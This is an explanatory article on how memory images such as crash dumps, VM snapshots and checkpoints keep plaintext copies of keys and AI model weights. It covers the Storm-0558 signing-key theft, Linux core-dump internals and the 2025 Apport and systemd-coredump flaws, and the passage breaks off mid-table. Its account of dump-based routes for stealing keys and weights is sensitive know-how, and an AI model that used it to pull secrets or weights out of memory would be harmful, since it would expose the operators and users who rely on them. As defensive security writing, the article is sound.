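# Crash dumps, VM snapshots and process checkpoints as plaintext copies of secrets and model weights

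## How decrypted secrets end up in memory images

A memory image is a saved copy of a computer's memory at one moment. Computers routinely make these copies. When an application crashes, the operating system may write the application's memory to a file so that a programmer can find the bug. An administrator who pauses a virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs on a real one, the host) saves its memory so that the machine can resume later. The copy contains whatever was in memory, including passwords, cryptographic keys and, on machines that run AI, the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model.

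The best-known suspected case concerns a signing key that the hacking group Storm-0558 used in 2023 to get into email accounts hosted by Microsoft. Microsoft first named a crash dump as the probable source, then acknowledged that it had never found a dump containing the key, so that explanation is still a hypothesis.

### Why the plaintext has to be there

Organisations commonly encrypt keys and weight files on disk (encryption at rest) and when sending them over a network. Both protections end when a program uses the data, because signing a message requires the actual private key and running a language model requires the actual weights. The program therefore decrypts the file into memory, where the plaintext stays for at least as long as the work lasts. That may be milliseconds for a key that unlocks one document, or weeks for a key that a server uses to sign login tokens or the weights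 of a model that answers requests around the clock.

Hardware can prevent this. A separate device can sign without releasing the key, and some processors can encrypt a virtual machine's memory so that the host can't read it (confidential computing). Without such hardware, encrypting the stored file does not protect the loaded copy. In *Achieving Zen*, a paper for a security conference in February 2026, Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues describe a forensic tool that reconstructs AI models from memory images. The tool can ignore any encryption of the model file because the loaded weights and code "exist decrypted in memory". They assume that no hardware memory encryption interferes.

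### Where in memory a secret can be

Operating systems manage memory in fixed-size blocks called pages, usually 4,096 bytes on PCs and servers. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Concepts overview*, x86 processors can also use "huge" pages of 2 MB or 1 GB. Each program uses its own virtual addresses, and the processor uses a set of tables to find the physical page for each one. The kernel, the core of the operating system that controls the hardware, maintains those tables. It also has memory for its own use, such as buffers for network packets and keystrokes. Ordinary programs cannot access this kernel memory, and their own pages make up user memory.

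A decrypted key normally sits in user memory, on the heap or stack, where a program keeps its working data. Linux calls this memory anonymous, meaning that no file on disk backs it. But the key or password may have passed through kernel buffers on its way there, and may still be in them.

The kernel's page cache can also hold plaintext from files. When a program reads a file, the kernel keeps the contents in this cache so that the next read need not wait for the disk. Programs can bypass the cache, but normal reads go through it, according to *Page Cache* in the Linux kernel documentation. If a weight file is on a disk with full-disk encryption, the kernel decrypts each block below the file system, so the page cache holds plaintext weights. If the program decrypts the file itself, the cache holds only the encrypted file, and the plaintext is in the program's own memory. Cached pages can stay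 in memory after the program exits, since the kernel need not reclaim them until it runs short of memory.

Large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have separate memory. The program typically reads the weights into main memory and then copies them to the GPU. The main-memory copy may then disappear or stay, depending on the software, so an image of main memory alone can contain all, some or none of the weights.

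### How long secrets stay

Programs rarely erase secrets promptly, which makes memory images more of a worry. Chow, Pfaff and colleagues at Stanford showed this in *Understanding Data Lifetime via Whole System Simulation* (2004). They simulated an entire PC in software and gave every byte of its memory a flag to mark whether it was sensitive. When the simulated processor copied a flagged byte or computed something from it, the result was flagged too. Searching memory for a password would have missed much of the sensitive data, because a password takes the form of keyboard codes, single characters and other encodings on its way from keyboard to screen.

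In one test, a password was typed into the Yahoo Mail login page in the Mozilla browser. After the browser was closed, traces of the password remained in its discarded text strings, in the windowing system's event queue, and in several kernel buffers, including one that collects keystrokes as a source of randomness. In a second test, a password was sent to an Apache web server running a small Perl script. After the server finished the request, the full password remained in cleartext in six kinds of buffer across the kernel, Apache and Perl. Windows 2000 kept at least two copies of a login password after login was complete.

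Secrets stayed in memory mostly because programmers neglected to wipe it before freeing it. Even when they did include a wipe, compilers sometimes removed it because nothing read the buffer afterwards, a problem that had affected cryptographic libraries written by experienced programmers. Chow and colleagues had already identified core dumps, hibernation and suspended virtual machines as ways for this leftover data to reach a disk.

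A year later, in *Shredding Your Garbage*, Chow, Pfaff and colleagues (2005) measured how long data remains in memory after it is released. They filled 64 MB of memory on Linux machines with 20-byte "stamps", released it, and counted the remaining stamps once a day while people used the computers for ordinary work. They used a different method to place a smaller amount on a Windows machine. Right after the release, they could find between 2 and 4 MB of stamps. Two weeks later, between 23 KB and 3 MB remained. The machine with the fewest, a Linux server, still had about 7 KB after four weeks, or roughly 350 intact stamps, each not much smaller than a key. Many were in gaps that new data never completely filled. Restarting without cutting the power left most of the memory uncleared on the machines they tested, and some IBM laptops retained stamps after 30 seconds without power.

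These machines are two decades old, so their figures should not be applied to current ones. The mechanism is general, however, and the same paper proposed wiping memory whenever a program releases it, which slows most workloads by only roughly 1%. This removes leftover data but not a key or model that the program is still using, which an image also captures.

### The kinds of memory image

The tools differ in how much memory they copy and where they put it.

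| Kind | What triggers it | Memory it covers | Where it goes by default | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core dump (Linux) | An application crash, or a command run on a live process | One process, mainly heap and stack | A system directory if systemd collects it; otherwise the program's working directory | Root only on recent Red Hat systems; in the working directory, usually the account that ran the program |
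| Kernel crash dump (Linux, "vmcore") | Failure of the kernel | Up to all of main memory; filtering can reduce it to kernel data | Typically `/var/crash`; administrators can choose a network server instead | Whoever the administrator's file permissions admit |
| Kernel crash dump (Windows) | A Stop error, the "blue screen" | All of main memory, kernel memory only, or a 64 KB summary, depending on the setting | `Memory.dmp` in the Windows folder; summaries in its `Minidump` folder | Normally administrators |
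| Heap dump (Java) | A request, or running out of memory if that option is on | The live objects of one Java program | The program's working directory | The account that ran the program, and others if permissions allow |
| Memory snapshot | An operator or backup tool saving a virtual machine | All of the virtual machine's memory | The host's storage | The host's administrators and anyone with access to that storage |
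| Live migration | An operator or scheduler moving a running virtual machine | All of the virtual machine's memory | No file; the copy crosses the network to another host | Administrators of both hosts, and eavesdroppers if the link is unencrypted |
| Process checkpoint | An operator or scheduler saving a process to restart it later | One process or a group of them | A directory that the operator chooses | Whoever can read that directory |
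| GPU checkpoint | As for a process checkpoint | The same, plus GPU memory | As for a process checkpoint | As for a process checkpoint |

Whether a given secret ends up in a dump file depends on small technical choices. By default, a Linux core dump includes anonymous memory but leaves out mapped files and memory-mapped device pages (Linux man-pages, *core(5)*, 2026). It therefore includes weights that a program has read onto its heap, but not weights in a file that the program has mapped directly into its address space, as some model-serving software does to save time. A decrypted key on the heap is in the dump however the weights were loaded.

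Kernel crash dumps vary even more in how much memory they contain. DISA (2026), the agency that writes security configuration guides for the US military, warns that they "may contain the full contents of system memory" and tells administrators to turn off the crash dump service on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10. But the dump tool can be set to leave some memory out. Red Hat's *Supported kdump configurations and targets* lists five classes of page it can omit, numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16: pages full of zeros, two kinds of cache page, user pages and free pages. Administrators add up the numbers of the classes they want to omit, so a setting of 31 omits all five and leaves kernel data. On Windows, Microsoft similarly distinguishes a complete dump, which may contain data from any running process, from a kernel dump, which omits the memory of user programs. It is therefore hard to judge whether a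 crash dump contains a key without knowing the setting used.

A virtual machine's owner has less control over which memory is written to disk. The software that runs virtual machines operates beneath the guest operating system and can write any part of the guest's memory to storage without the guest detecting it, as Chow and colleagues pointed out in 2004. A program inside the guest may have asked its kernel never to write a certain page to disk, but that request isn't passed on to the host.

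### How an image differs from a live read

An intruder with administrator rights on a machine can usually read a secret directly from a running program's memory, but only while the secret is loaded. A memory image keeps the secret available after that. The image still contains the key even after the process ends, the machine restarts, and the operator wipes the disk that held the original key file. How long the image lasts often depends on routine cleanup. By default, systemd, which starts and supervises services on most Linux systems, deletes the core dumps it collects after a few days, but that limit doesn't apply to a dump someone has attached to a bug report.

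The copy also loses the protection the secret had in memory, where the kernel kept other programs out, and is only as protected as its new location. By default, the Linux kernel writes a core dump into the crashing program's working directory, a policy that systemd's maintainers call "highly problematic". Chow and colleagues cite an early example in which the file-transfer server in the Solaris operating system left core dumps containing passwords in a directory that anonymous visitors could download from. Stricter defaults create pressure to loosen them. On versions 8 and 9 of Red Hat's Linux, only root, the administrator account, can read the dumps that systemd collects, and Red Hat published *How to set permissions on a core captured by systemd-coredump?* because customers need to give developers access to them. Encrypting the disk protects the dumps from a thief who takes the drive, but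 not from someone with permission to open the file on the running system.

The operating system, the virtualisation software or a debugger makes the copy as part of its normal operation, so nobody has to break in to create the file. A security team watching for malicious programs has little reason to react to another crash dump.

### Keys and weights differ in size

All of this applies to both keys and weights, but stealing weights means copying far more data. A 256-bit key takes 32 bytes, so an ordinary 4,096-byte memory page could hold 128 of them. Private keys for RSA, an older and still common signature system, are larger, at around one or two kilobytes. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters, at 2 bytes each, take 140 GB, or about 34 million pages, which is more than four billion times the size of the 256-bit key. At 1 byte per parameter, they take 70 GB.

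Almost any image that includes the right memory page is enough to recover a key. Even a fragment of released memory can easily contain all 32 bytes, and a dump truncated by a size limit may still include the key. Model weights are harder to recover in full. A truncated image loses whole layers, and only fragments remain of a model that has been unloaded. Even a complete image of one process may hold only part of the model, because 140 GB of weights does not fit on a GPU with 80 GB of memory. Operators split such models across several GPUs, often with a separate process for each.

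The size of a dump also affects whether anyone notices it. Microsoft describes a 50 GB dump from a server with 1 TB of memory as hard to work with and sometimes impossible to open in debugging tools. A full set of weights, at 140 GB, is nearly three times that size, and a file that large can fill a disk and set off alarms. Sending it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about 19 minutes at full speed, which would delay a thief but not prevent the theft. The file may also not stand out on storage where virtual machine snapshots and training files of this size are created and deleted every day.

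An image that contains a key may be just as large, but a thief who can search it in place needs to take only the 32-byte key, which is short enough to copy by hand.

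## The Storm-0558 signing key and the missing crash dump

In May and June 2023, Storm-0558, a hacking group with ties to the Chinese government, broke into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals around the world. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. It got in by forging login tokens, which it signed with a private key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board, a panel of US officials and private-sector experts, questioned Microsoft, its competitors and several victims.

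Nobody outside Storm-0558 is known to have established how the group got the key. The State Department's security staff, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. They noticed odd access to mailboxes on 15 June, using a log that Microsoft then supplied only with a premium licence. Microsoft first assumed that the hackers had stolen passwords or infected devices. On 26 June it found that its identity system had not issued the tokens the hackers used.

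### Why a consumer key opened government mail

When someone signs in to webmail, an identity system checks the password and issues a token, a short signed statement of who the user is. The mail server checks the token's signature instead of asking for the password again. The identity system signs with a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check a signature but not to make one. Whoever has the private key can write a valid token for any user. Microsoft's system accepted tokens that it had never issued. But Google, according to the Board, had rebuilt its identity system to check as many tokens as possible against a database of those it had issued.

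Microsoft has separate identity systems for consumers and for organisations. The stolen key belonged to the consumer system and should have worked only there. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why it also worked elsewhere. In September 2018, Microsoft began publishing the public keys of both systems at one address, for applications that serve both kinds of customer. These applications have to check that a token's signature is valid and that the key is allowed to sign for that kind of account. Microsoft's code library checked only the signature, but the mail system's developers assumed that it did both checks when they switched to the shared address in 2022. From then on, the mail system would accept a token for a government mailbox even if it was signed with a consumer key.

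If Storm-0558 took the key in 2021, as Microsoft later suggested, it could not yet use the key to access enterprise mail through this flaw, so the group either took it for another purpose or kept it until it became more useful. Microsoft doesn't know when the group discovered the flaw and suspects it did so by trial and error.

Microsoft had also planned to retire the key in March 2021 but put this off. Staff replaced consumer signing keys by hand and infrequently, and they stopped in 2021 after a major outage linked to the procedure. Microsoft had no automatic alerts about the age of active keys. The delay matters for the crash dump theory because a copy of the key made in 2021 would still have worked in 2023. If the key had been retired, a forgotten memory image containing it would have been of little use to a thief.

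### Microsoft's account of September 2023

Microsoft kept its signing system in an isolated production environment. Employees needed dedicated accounts, special workstations and hardware tokens to get in, and could not use email or browse the web there. They did their ordinary work on a separate corporate network that was connected to the internet and more exposed to phishing. Company policy was that keys should never leave production. Any explanation of the theft therefore had to show either how the key reached the corporate network or how the thieves got into production.

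On 6 September 2023 Microsoft published an explanation in which the key had crossed by accident:

1. In April 2021 the consumer signing system crashed, which left a dump of the crashed process.
2. The dump should have had sensitive data removed (redaction), but a race condition, a bug that depends on the timing of simultaneous operations, left the key in it.
3. The systems that should have noticed key material in the dump failed to do so.
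4. The dump, which Microsoft believed to be clean, went to a debugging environment on the corporate network.
5. Credential scanning, an automated search of files for keys and passwords, missed the key there too.
6. Storm-0558 later compromised the corporate account of an engineer who had access to the debugging environment.

Microsoft had no logs of the last step, the copying of the key, because it had not kept them long enough. It called this route "the most probable mechanism", so its account of the theft was an inference from the start. But it presented the earlier steps as findings, marked the race condition and both detection failures as corrected, and announced that the technical investigation had concluded, so a customer would reasonably have considered the matter closed.

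The account has some gaps. The key was due for retirement in March 2021, a month before the crash. Microsoft delayed the retirement, so the signing process may well have had the key loaded in April, but the company did not say whether it had. The kind of dump is also slightly unclear. Microsoft described a snapshot of the crashed process, which would be a core dump. However, the Board defined a crash dump in a footnote as the file Windows produces when the whole system crashes, which on some settings would leave out the signing program's memory. Microsoft's description is probably more reliable because the system was its own, but confirming it would require the file itself.

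### The correction of March 2024

Microsoft realised soon after publication that parts of this account were wrong and told the Board so in a November 2023 interview, but it did not correct the public version then. The Board asked several times whether Microsoft would issue a correction. In one written reply, Microsoft said that describing its deliberations would disclose legally privileged information. Microsoft published the correction on 12 March 2024, more than six months after the original post and eight days before the date on the Board's report.

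The main change was that Microsoft now said it had "not found a crash dump containing the impacted key material". The whole chain of events it had described depended on that dump.

In September, Microsoft had said the race condition explained why the key was in the crash dump. In March, it still cited the bug, but wrote that it affected only whether the dump could leave the secure environment, not whether the key could be in the dump. That left no published reason for redaction to have failed. The redaction software may have had some other fault, may not have covered this key, or may have worked perfectly. The first improvement Microsoft had listed was fixing the race condition that let the key into crash dumps, but if the March account is right, that fix did nothing to keep keys out of them.

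Microsoft also weakened its claim about moving the dump. It had called the transfer consistent with its standard debugging process, which would suggest that engineers routinely moved dumps. It now said that moving dumps out had been "not prohibited in the past, and thus could have happened". The lack of a prohibition is much weaker evidence than a standard practice, because it shows only that an engineer could have moved a dump without breaking a rule.

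In September, Microsoft marked the credential scanning failure as corrected. It later acknowledged that its continuing investigation had revealed limitations in the scanning, which it would address as it found them.

Microsoft kept a broader "leading hypothesis" that operational errors had let key material out of the signing environment, and that Storm-0558 had then reached it in a debugging environment through an engineer's account. This wording doesn't mention a crash dump, and according to the Board, Microsoft had by then concluded that the dump theory was "no longer any more probable than other theories". The two positions are compatible if Microsoft still believed that the key had leaked to the debugging environment but no longer favoured any particular kind of file. The Board nevertheless complained that Microsoft had not clearly given up the dump as a likely cause, and it is hard to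 tell from the correction how likely the company thought it was.

Microsoft told the Board early on that the errors were "not material". Its president, Brad Smith, made a similar argument when he testified to a House committee in June 2024. According to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript, he called the dump account "a theory, a hypothesis" that had changed, but not in a way that gave anyone information they could act on. He also conceded that Microsoft had updated the post "at least one time too few". TechTarget's *Congress grills Microsoft president over security failures* reports that the delay surprised him more than anything else in the Board's report, and that he had asked his staff about it.

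The Board's argument seems stronger than Smith's. The Board considered losing a key by unknown means far more serious than losing one by a known route, because the company can't tell whether the weakness is still there. Smith is right that customers could not have repaired Microsoft's signing system whichever theory was right, but they could decide how far to rely on Microsoft, and for that they needed to know whether it had found and fixed the weakness. In September Microsoft had named specific faults and reported them fixed, but six months later it could not show that those faults had leaked the key.

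### Which links still stand

The table sorts the steps by the evidence now public. "Established" means the Board reported the step as fact. "Asserted" means Microsoft has stated the step and not retracted it, but has published no evidence for it. "Withdrawn" means Microsoft no longer claims to know that the step happened, though it may have.

| Step | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The signing system crashed in April 2021 and left a dump | Asserted | Microsoft did not retract the crash, but has not published evidence of it |
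| The dump contained the key because of a race condition | Withdrawn | Microsoft found no such dump and now says the bug had a different effect |
| Checks on the dump missed the key | Withdrawn in effect | Microsoft knows of no dump in which they had a key to miss |
| The dump went to the debugging environment | Withdrawn | Microsoft now says only that this could have happened |
| Credential scanning missed the key there | Withdrawn in effect | The scanner had limitations, but Microsoft has not shown that the key was there |
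| Storm-0558 compromised an engineer's corporate account | Established | The Board dates this to between April and August 2021 and describes the method |
| The account had access to the debugging environment | Asserted | Microsoft stated this in 2023 and its leading hypothesis still depends on it |
| Storm-0558 copied the key from there | Asserted, as a hypothesis | Microsoft has never had logs of it |

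The compromise of the engineer's account is the only established step, and it is not necessarily connected to a crash dump. The Board stated that Microsoft has "no evidence or logs" showing that the key was ever in a crash dump or that anyone took it from one.

### Why Microsoft suspected a leak at all

The crash dump explanation was one of 46 hypotheses that Microsoft drew up. Others included a quantum computer able to break the cryptography and an insider who had stolen the key as it was being made. For each hypothesis, Microsoft assigned teams that tried to prove how the theft had occurred, that it could no longer occur in the same way, and that Microsoft would now detect it. Nine months after discovering the intrusion, Microsoft told the Board that this work was still going on.

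Microsoft found no sign that anyone had broken into the signing system, and its search for a malicious insider found nothing. Largely for that reason, a leak became an attractive explanation. The key might have left the system in a crash dump, which is a natural candidate because engineers have an ordinary reason to move one.

Storm-0558 may have stolen the key during its 2021 intrusion into Microsoft's corporate network. Microsoft had bought Affirmed Networks, a 5G technology company, in April 2020. It believes that Storm-0558 had already infected an Affirmed engineer's device. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer corporate credentials that worked from the infected device. Storm-0558 captured a login token and replayed it to enter the network as the engineer. The group then went through documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, apparently looking for information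 about how the company managed its cloud and identity systems.

That target would suit a group interested in signing keys. The timing also fits, since the intrusion took place between April and August 2021 and the supposed crash was in April. But Microsoft has no direct evidence linking the two incidents. It considers them connected because it knows of no other time Storm-0558 got into its network. This is rather weak support, because the theft went unnoticed for an unknown length of time, and a group that could take a key without leaving a trace may also have entered the network undetected at another time.

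It's also unclear why an engineer who came from a 5G company would have had access to dumps from the consumer signing system. Microsoft has said that the engineer's account could access the debugging environment. If so, that environment must have been open to people whose work had little to do with signing keys, and an attacker who compromised any of their accounts could have reached any dump in it.

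The missing dump does not refute the theory. Someone could have deleted a file from 2021 before Microsoft began looking for it in 2023, and the logs that might have recorded a download were gone. Microsoft extended its investigation to search its entire network for the key, and the Board reported that this search was still under way in 2024. Failing to find the key years later changes the odds only a little, although finding it would have been strong evidence.

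### The route was open

Microsoft retracted claims about what happened in 2021 but did not withdraw several admissions about what was possible. It accepted that a crash dump could have included key material and could have left the signing environment. It knew of a bug that affected whether a dump could get out, and no rule prohibited engineers from taking one. Whether or not Storm-0558 used it, there was a route from one of Microsoft's most restricted systems to a network where people read email.

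The protections around production offered little defence against this route. Background checks, hardware tokens and special workstations keep unauthorised people out of the signing system, but an engineer who takes a dump away to find a bug is authorised, and a thief can steal the key from that dump without entering production. The key is then safe only if it has been removed from the dump. In Microsoft's original account, staff treated the dump differently because they wrongly believed redaction had removed the key. After that, an automated scanner was the only safeguard against exposing the key to anyone with access to the debugging environment.

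A leaked dump, if there was one, would have been a much smaller incident without two failures unrelated to memory images. The Board pointed out that the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing its keys. Without the validation flaw, the key would not have opened the mail of the State Department or any other enterprise customer.

### What Microsoft has changed

The clearest change Microsoft reported on dumps, in its March 2024 correction, is that its debugging process now prohibits taking such material out of production. In September 2023 it had already reported better prevention and detection of keys in dumps and better scanning of the debugging environment. It gave no figures for how well these measures work, and its later admission about scanning is a reason to treat the claims with some caution.

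In his written testimony to the House committee, *Microsoft’s work to strengthen cybersecurity protection*, Smith (2024) accepted responsibility for every issue the Board had raised. He reported that Microsoft was moving both identity systems to hardware security modules (HSMs), devices built to generate and store keys so that other machines cannot simply read them. The move was part of the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme launched in November 2023.

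By September 2024, Microsoft had finished moving the signing keys for its public and US government clouds to an HSM service. According to the announcement, quoted by TechTarget, the service would "generate, store, and automatically rotate" the keys. Automatic rotation directly addresses the problem of the seven-year-old key, because a key leaked in a dump stops being useful once Microsoft has replaced it and its systems no longer accept it.

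It is less certain that the keys now stay out of ordinary memory altogether. They would if the HSMs also made the signatures, but the quoted announcement covers only generating, storing and rotating keys. Microsoft's April 2025 progress report, *Securing our future* (2025), describes further protection for the signing machines. Microsoft combined HSMs with a Windows feature that isolates part of a computer's memory, and it moved the consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines, whose memory is encrypted so that the host can't read it. By November 2025, it had moved about 95% of the virtual machines that sign tokens for organisations as well.

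This effort would make most sense if the signing machines still had keys, or something equally sensitive, in memory. The Board accepted that traditional HSMs may not handle signing at very large scale, and recommended isolated storage that releases keys as little as possible. Microsoft has since begun building its own HSM chips into its cloud servers, partly to avoid the delay of contacting a separate device. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) presents the chips as protection for cloud and AI workloads, but the summary does not specify whether the signing services use them.

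Other changes would limit the damage from a stolen key. Microsoft now uses a standard library to validate more than 94% of the tokens from its identity system for organisations, at least within its own services, so fewer teams can repeat the mail developers' mistake. It has also divided many kinds of signing key so that each covers less. Microsoft's November 2025 report, *Securing our future*, gives a figure of 99.5% for finding and fixing live secrets in code. A search of source code does not inspect crash dumps, so this figure does not cover the failure described in 2023.

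Microsoft also set a two-year minimum for keeping security logs, which would have helped only partly in the Storm-0558 case. The company identified the stolen key in late June 2023, so two years of logs would have reached back to late June 2021, roughly the middle of the period in which the group had access to the engineer's account. A theft in April or May 2021 would still have left no record. The Board recommended keeping logs for as long as a key is in use and at least two years afterwards. For this key, that would have meant keeping all logs since 2016.

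None of these changes depended on finding the cause, and Microsoft does not appear to have found it. In April 2025 it still referred to "the attack vectors that we suspect the actor used". The announcement of its July 2026 report, *Securing our future* (2026), has new figures for the isolation of credentials between environments, now at 98.7%, but no explanation of how Storm-0558 obtained the key.

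## Core dumps of crashed applications

If a crash dump did leak the Storm-0558 key, it was probably a core dump. Microsoft has published little about how its signing system writes and checks such dumps. Linux handles core dumps with open-source code, so each step is public, including those that have failed.

### From the crash to the file

A core dump usually begins with a signal, a short notice from the kernel to a process. For example, the kernel sends a segmentation fault when a program tries to use memory it isn't allowed to access. Unless the program handles the signal, the kernel ends the process and saves an image of its memory. A programmer can also dump a running process with `gcore`, a command in the gdb debugger.

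The kernel writes only some of a process's memory to a core dump. That memory consists of regions, or mappings, such as the heap, the stack and any files the program has mapped. Each process has a setting, `coredump_filter`, with one bit for each kind of mapping. According to the Linux man-pages, the default turns on four of the nine bits, which cover private anonymous memory, shared anonymous memory, private huge pages, and the header pages that help a debugger identify program files. The default leaves out mapped files and shared huge pages. A new process inherits the filter from its parent, so an administrator can set it once in the script that starts a server.

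A system-wide setting, `core_pattern`, determines where the dump goes. Its default value, `core`, is a file name, so the kernel writes the dump to the working directory. If the value starts with a pipe symbol, the kernel runs the rest as a command and pipes the dump to it. Most big distributions now use such a handler. Ubuntu has its own, Apport, while Fedora, SUSE, Arch and recent versions of Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL) use systemd-coredump, according to Qualys, a security company. Debian installs neither by default.

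The handler runs as root on the host, even if the crash happened inside a container (a group of processes with its own isolated view of the system). By default, systemd-coredump saves a container's dumps on the host, in `/var/lib/systemd/coredump/`, so the people who run the container may never see these copies of its memory.

Two common ways of turning off dumps are also less reliable than they appear. The traditional method is to set a process's core size limit to zero, but when the kernel pipes the dump to a handler, it doesn't enforce that limit and can only pass it to the handler to apply. The other is to tell systemd-coredump to store nothing. According to systemd's *coredump.conf*, the handler still writes the dump to disk temporarily to extract a stack trace (the list of function calls that led to the crash). To prevent this, the administrator must also set the maximum size for processing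 to zero.

### The dumpable flag

A set-user-ID (SUID) program runs with the rights of the program file's owner, usually root, instead of those of the user who starts it. For example, `unix_chkpwd` checks a user's password, so it has to read `/etc/shadow`, a file of password hashes that ordinary users can't open. If users could read the core dumps of SUID programs, they could get the hashes by making `unix_chkpwd` crash.

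To prevent this, the kernel keeps a "dumpable" flag for every process. Its normal value is 1, which allows a dump that the user may read. Linux man-pages' *PR_SET_DUMPABLE* (2026) lists the events that make the kernel reset the flag to a system-wide value, `suid_dumpable`, such as starting an SUID program that changes the process's effective user, or switching to another user ID later. Oracle explains that 0 means no dump, 2 means a dump that only root may read, and 1 treats the process like any other and is meant only for debugging. The kernel's default is 0, but distributions with a crash handler often choose 2 so that they can still diagnose crashes in privileged programs.

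The flag is also needed for programs that give up their privileges, because it records that they used to have them, which their current user ID doesn't show. When someone logs in over SSH, the standard protocol for remote access, a server process that started as root switches to that person's account. Its user ID then looks ordinary, but its memory may still contain private keys and password hashes, according to an advisory on the security site Openwall (2026).

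When a handler processes the dump, the kernel can't enforce all of this, because the handler creates the file and sets its permissions. systemd-coredump lets only root read the dumps of privileged programs, but it can let users read the dumps of their own ordinary programs. Red Hat's support article describes the files as readable by root alone. That description must be incomplete, because the attack described next worked on default RHEL 9 systems and depended on this user access.

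### What Qualys found in 2025

In May 2025, Qualys' *Local information disclosure in apport and systemd-coredump* described a flaw in each handler, Apport (CVE-2025-5054) and systemd-coredump (CVE-2025-4598). Both flaws let someone with an ordinary account on a machine read the memory of privileged programs.

The two flaws had the same cause. The handler received the dump from the kernel, then looked up the crashed process by its number to find out whether it had been privileged. Linux reuses process numbers, so an attacker could replace the crashed process with a harmless one that had the same number before the handler looked it up. The handler would then apply the harmless process's permissions to the privileged process's memory.

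Apport checked whether the crashed process had been replaced, but only after running the function that forwards dumps into containers, so it could send the dump to a container the attacker controlled. systemd-coredump had no protection against replacement. Qualys demonstrated the attacks on Ubuntu 24.04 and on Fedora 40 and 41, in both cases by recovering password hashes from a dump of `unix_chkpwd`. On Ubuntu, they almost always recovered some of the hashes, and occasionally the entire file.

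Late in this work, Qualys noticed that systemd-coredump had a simpler problem. It compared user IDs itself instead of checking the kernel's dumpable flag. A root daemon (a background service) that had switched to the attacker's account passed this test without having to be replaced. Dumps of the SSH server, a login component and the task scheduler contained password hashes, other users' scheduled tasks and half of the SSH server's private host key. That key proves the server's identity to people who connect, so an attacker who has all of it can impersonate the server.

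Qualys did not specify which half of the key its researchers recovered, and the severity depends on that. OpenSSH stores this type of private key as 64 bytes, of which 32 are secret and 32 repeat the public key. The recovered half might therefore be the whole secret, none of it, or a part too small to be useful. This is still firmer evidence than anything in the Microsoft case, because the dumps existed and the researchers found key material in them.

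### The fixes and the score

The main fix makes systemd-coredump check the flag, whose value the kernel can pass to it along with the dump. A user now gets access only if that value is exactly 1 and the older checks also pass. An attacker who replaces the process afterwards can't change the value the kernel has already sent.

For the second fix, the kernel developer Christian Brauner added a way to give the handler a pidfd, a process handle that, unlike a process number, always refers to the same process. This lets the handler tell whether it is examining the process that crashed. Van der Waa (2025) reported that Brauner had also adapted the change for six older kernel series, going back to version 5.4. systemd's developers also stopped systemd-coredump from forwarding the dumps of non-dumpable processes into containers (Solar Designer, 2025).

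Administrators who couldn't update at once could set `suid_dumpable` to 0. This blocks both attacks, but it also prevents crash dumps of every program that changes privileges. Ubuntu's update initially stopped Apport from producing core dumps inside containers. *USN-7545-2* (2025) corrected this on 9 June.

Red Hat took much longer, releasing its fix for RHEL 9 on 3 December 2025 (*RHSA-2025:22660*) and its fix for RHEL 10 on 20 May 2026 (*RHSA-2026:18153*), nearly a year after the disclosure. The severity score may be part of the reason. Both flaws scored 4.7 out of 10, or "medium", on the CVSS scale, mainly because an attacker needs an account on the machine and has to win a race against the handler. In *Apport local information disclosure vulnerability fixes available*, Galland (2025), writing for Ubuntu's publisher Canonical, also considered the practical impact limited because the demonstrated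 attack leaks password hashes, and an attacker still has to guess the passwords.

Solar Designer initially found the score reasonable but by August 2025 argued that it could be as high as 7.1. A finished exploit worked quickly and reliably on many systems, and the flaw exposed data belonging to programs other than systemd. CIQ adopted 7.1 internally to give the fix higher priority. The higher score seems more accurate for systemd-coredump, because the attack on daemons exposed a host key as well as hashes and doesn't require replacing a process at the right instant, which is fairly described as "high complexity". Galland's assessment fits Apport better, since Qualys reported the daemon attack only against systemd-coredump.

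### Earlier and later flaws

Qualys' advisory lists four earlier Apport flaws that also involved a replaced process, with CVE numbers from 2015 to 2021, and three others that involved containers. Apport's developers added checks over the years, but Qualys eventually found that one of them, which compared start times, provided no security.

systemd-coredump had a more basic failure. Until December 2022 it let users read all of their core files, including those of SUID programs, so anyone could crash a program such as `su` and read the password hashes. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2022-4415* describes the cause as ignoring the `suid_dumpable` setting. The repair added the user ID comparison that Qualys got around in 2025. In other words, systemd's developers responded to an ignored kernel setting by writing a separate test, and had to add the kernel's own flag two and a half years later.

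Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-5467* (2025) describes a later, minor flaw in Apport, published that December and scored 3.3, which could give crash files the wrong group owner and so expose them to more people than intended. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-77113* (2026) describes another, from August 2026, in which a malicious crash report could overwrite files on the machine of anyone who unpacked it with Apport's tool. This second flaw doesn't leak memory, but it is a reason for developers to be careful with crash reports from strangers.

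The most serious flaw was in the kernel, which also checks the flag when one process tries to inspect another. Qualys' *CVE-2026-46333* (2026) showed that this check could fail while a privileged process was exiting. The kernel releases a process's memory before it closes its files, and it skipped the check once the memory was gone. An ordinary user could then briefly take over files that the process still had open, including SSH host keys and `/etc/shadow`, and with some programs could run commands as root. The flaw had been in Linux since November 2016.

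That attack does not use a core dump, so a machine with dumps switched off was still vulnerable. OSV's *CVE-2026-46333* scores the vulnerability 7.1 and quotes the kernel developers' explanation that dumpability "is fundamentally about the memory image". The developers had come to rely on dumpability for decisions unrelated to memory. Red Hat had released all its fixes by July 2026, according to its *RHSB-2026-004 Process Exit Race Condition* (2026).

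### What an inference server's dump contains

An inference server, the program that runs a trained AI model to answer requests, is normally an unprivileged process, so its dumpable flag is 1. Anyone who controls the account it runs under may be able to read its core dump without exploiting any flaw. Whether the dump contains the model depends on how the server loaded the weights.

| Copy of the weights | In the dump by default? | Reason |
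|---|---|---|
| Private buffer in main memory | Yes | It is private anonymous memory |
| Mapped weight file, unchanged | No | The default filter leaves out mapped files |
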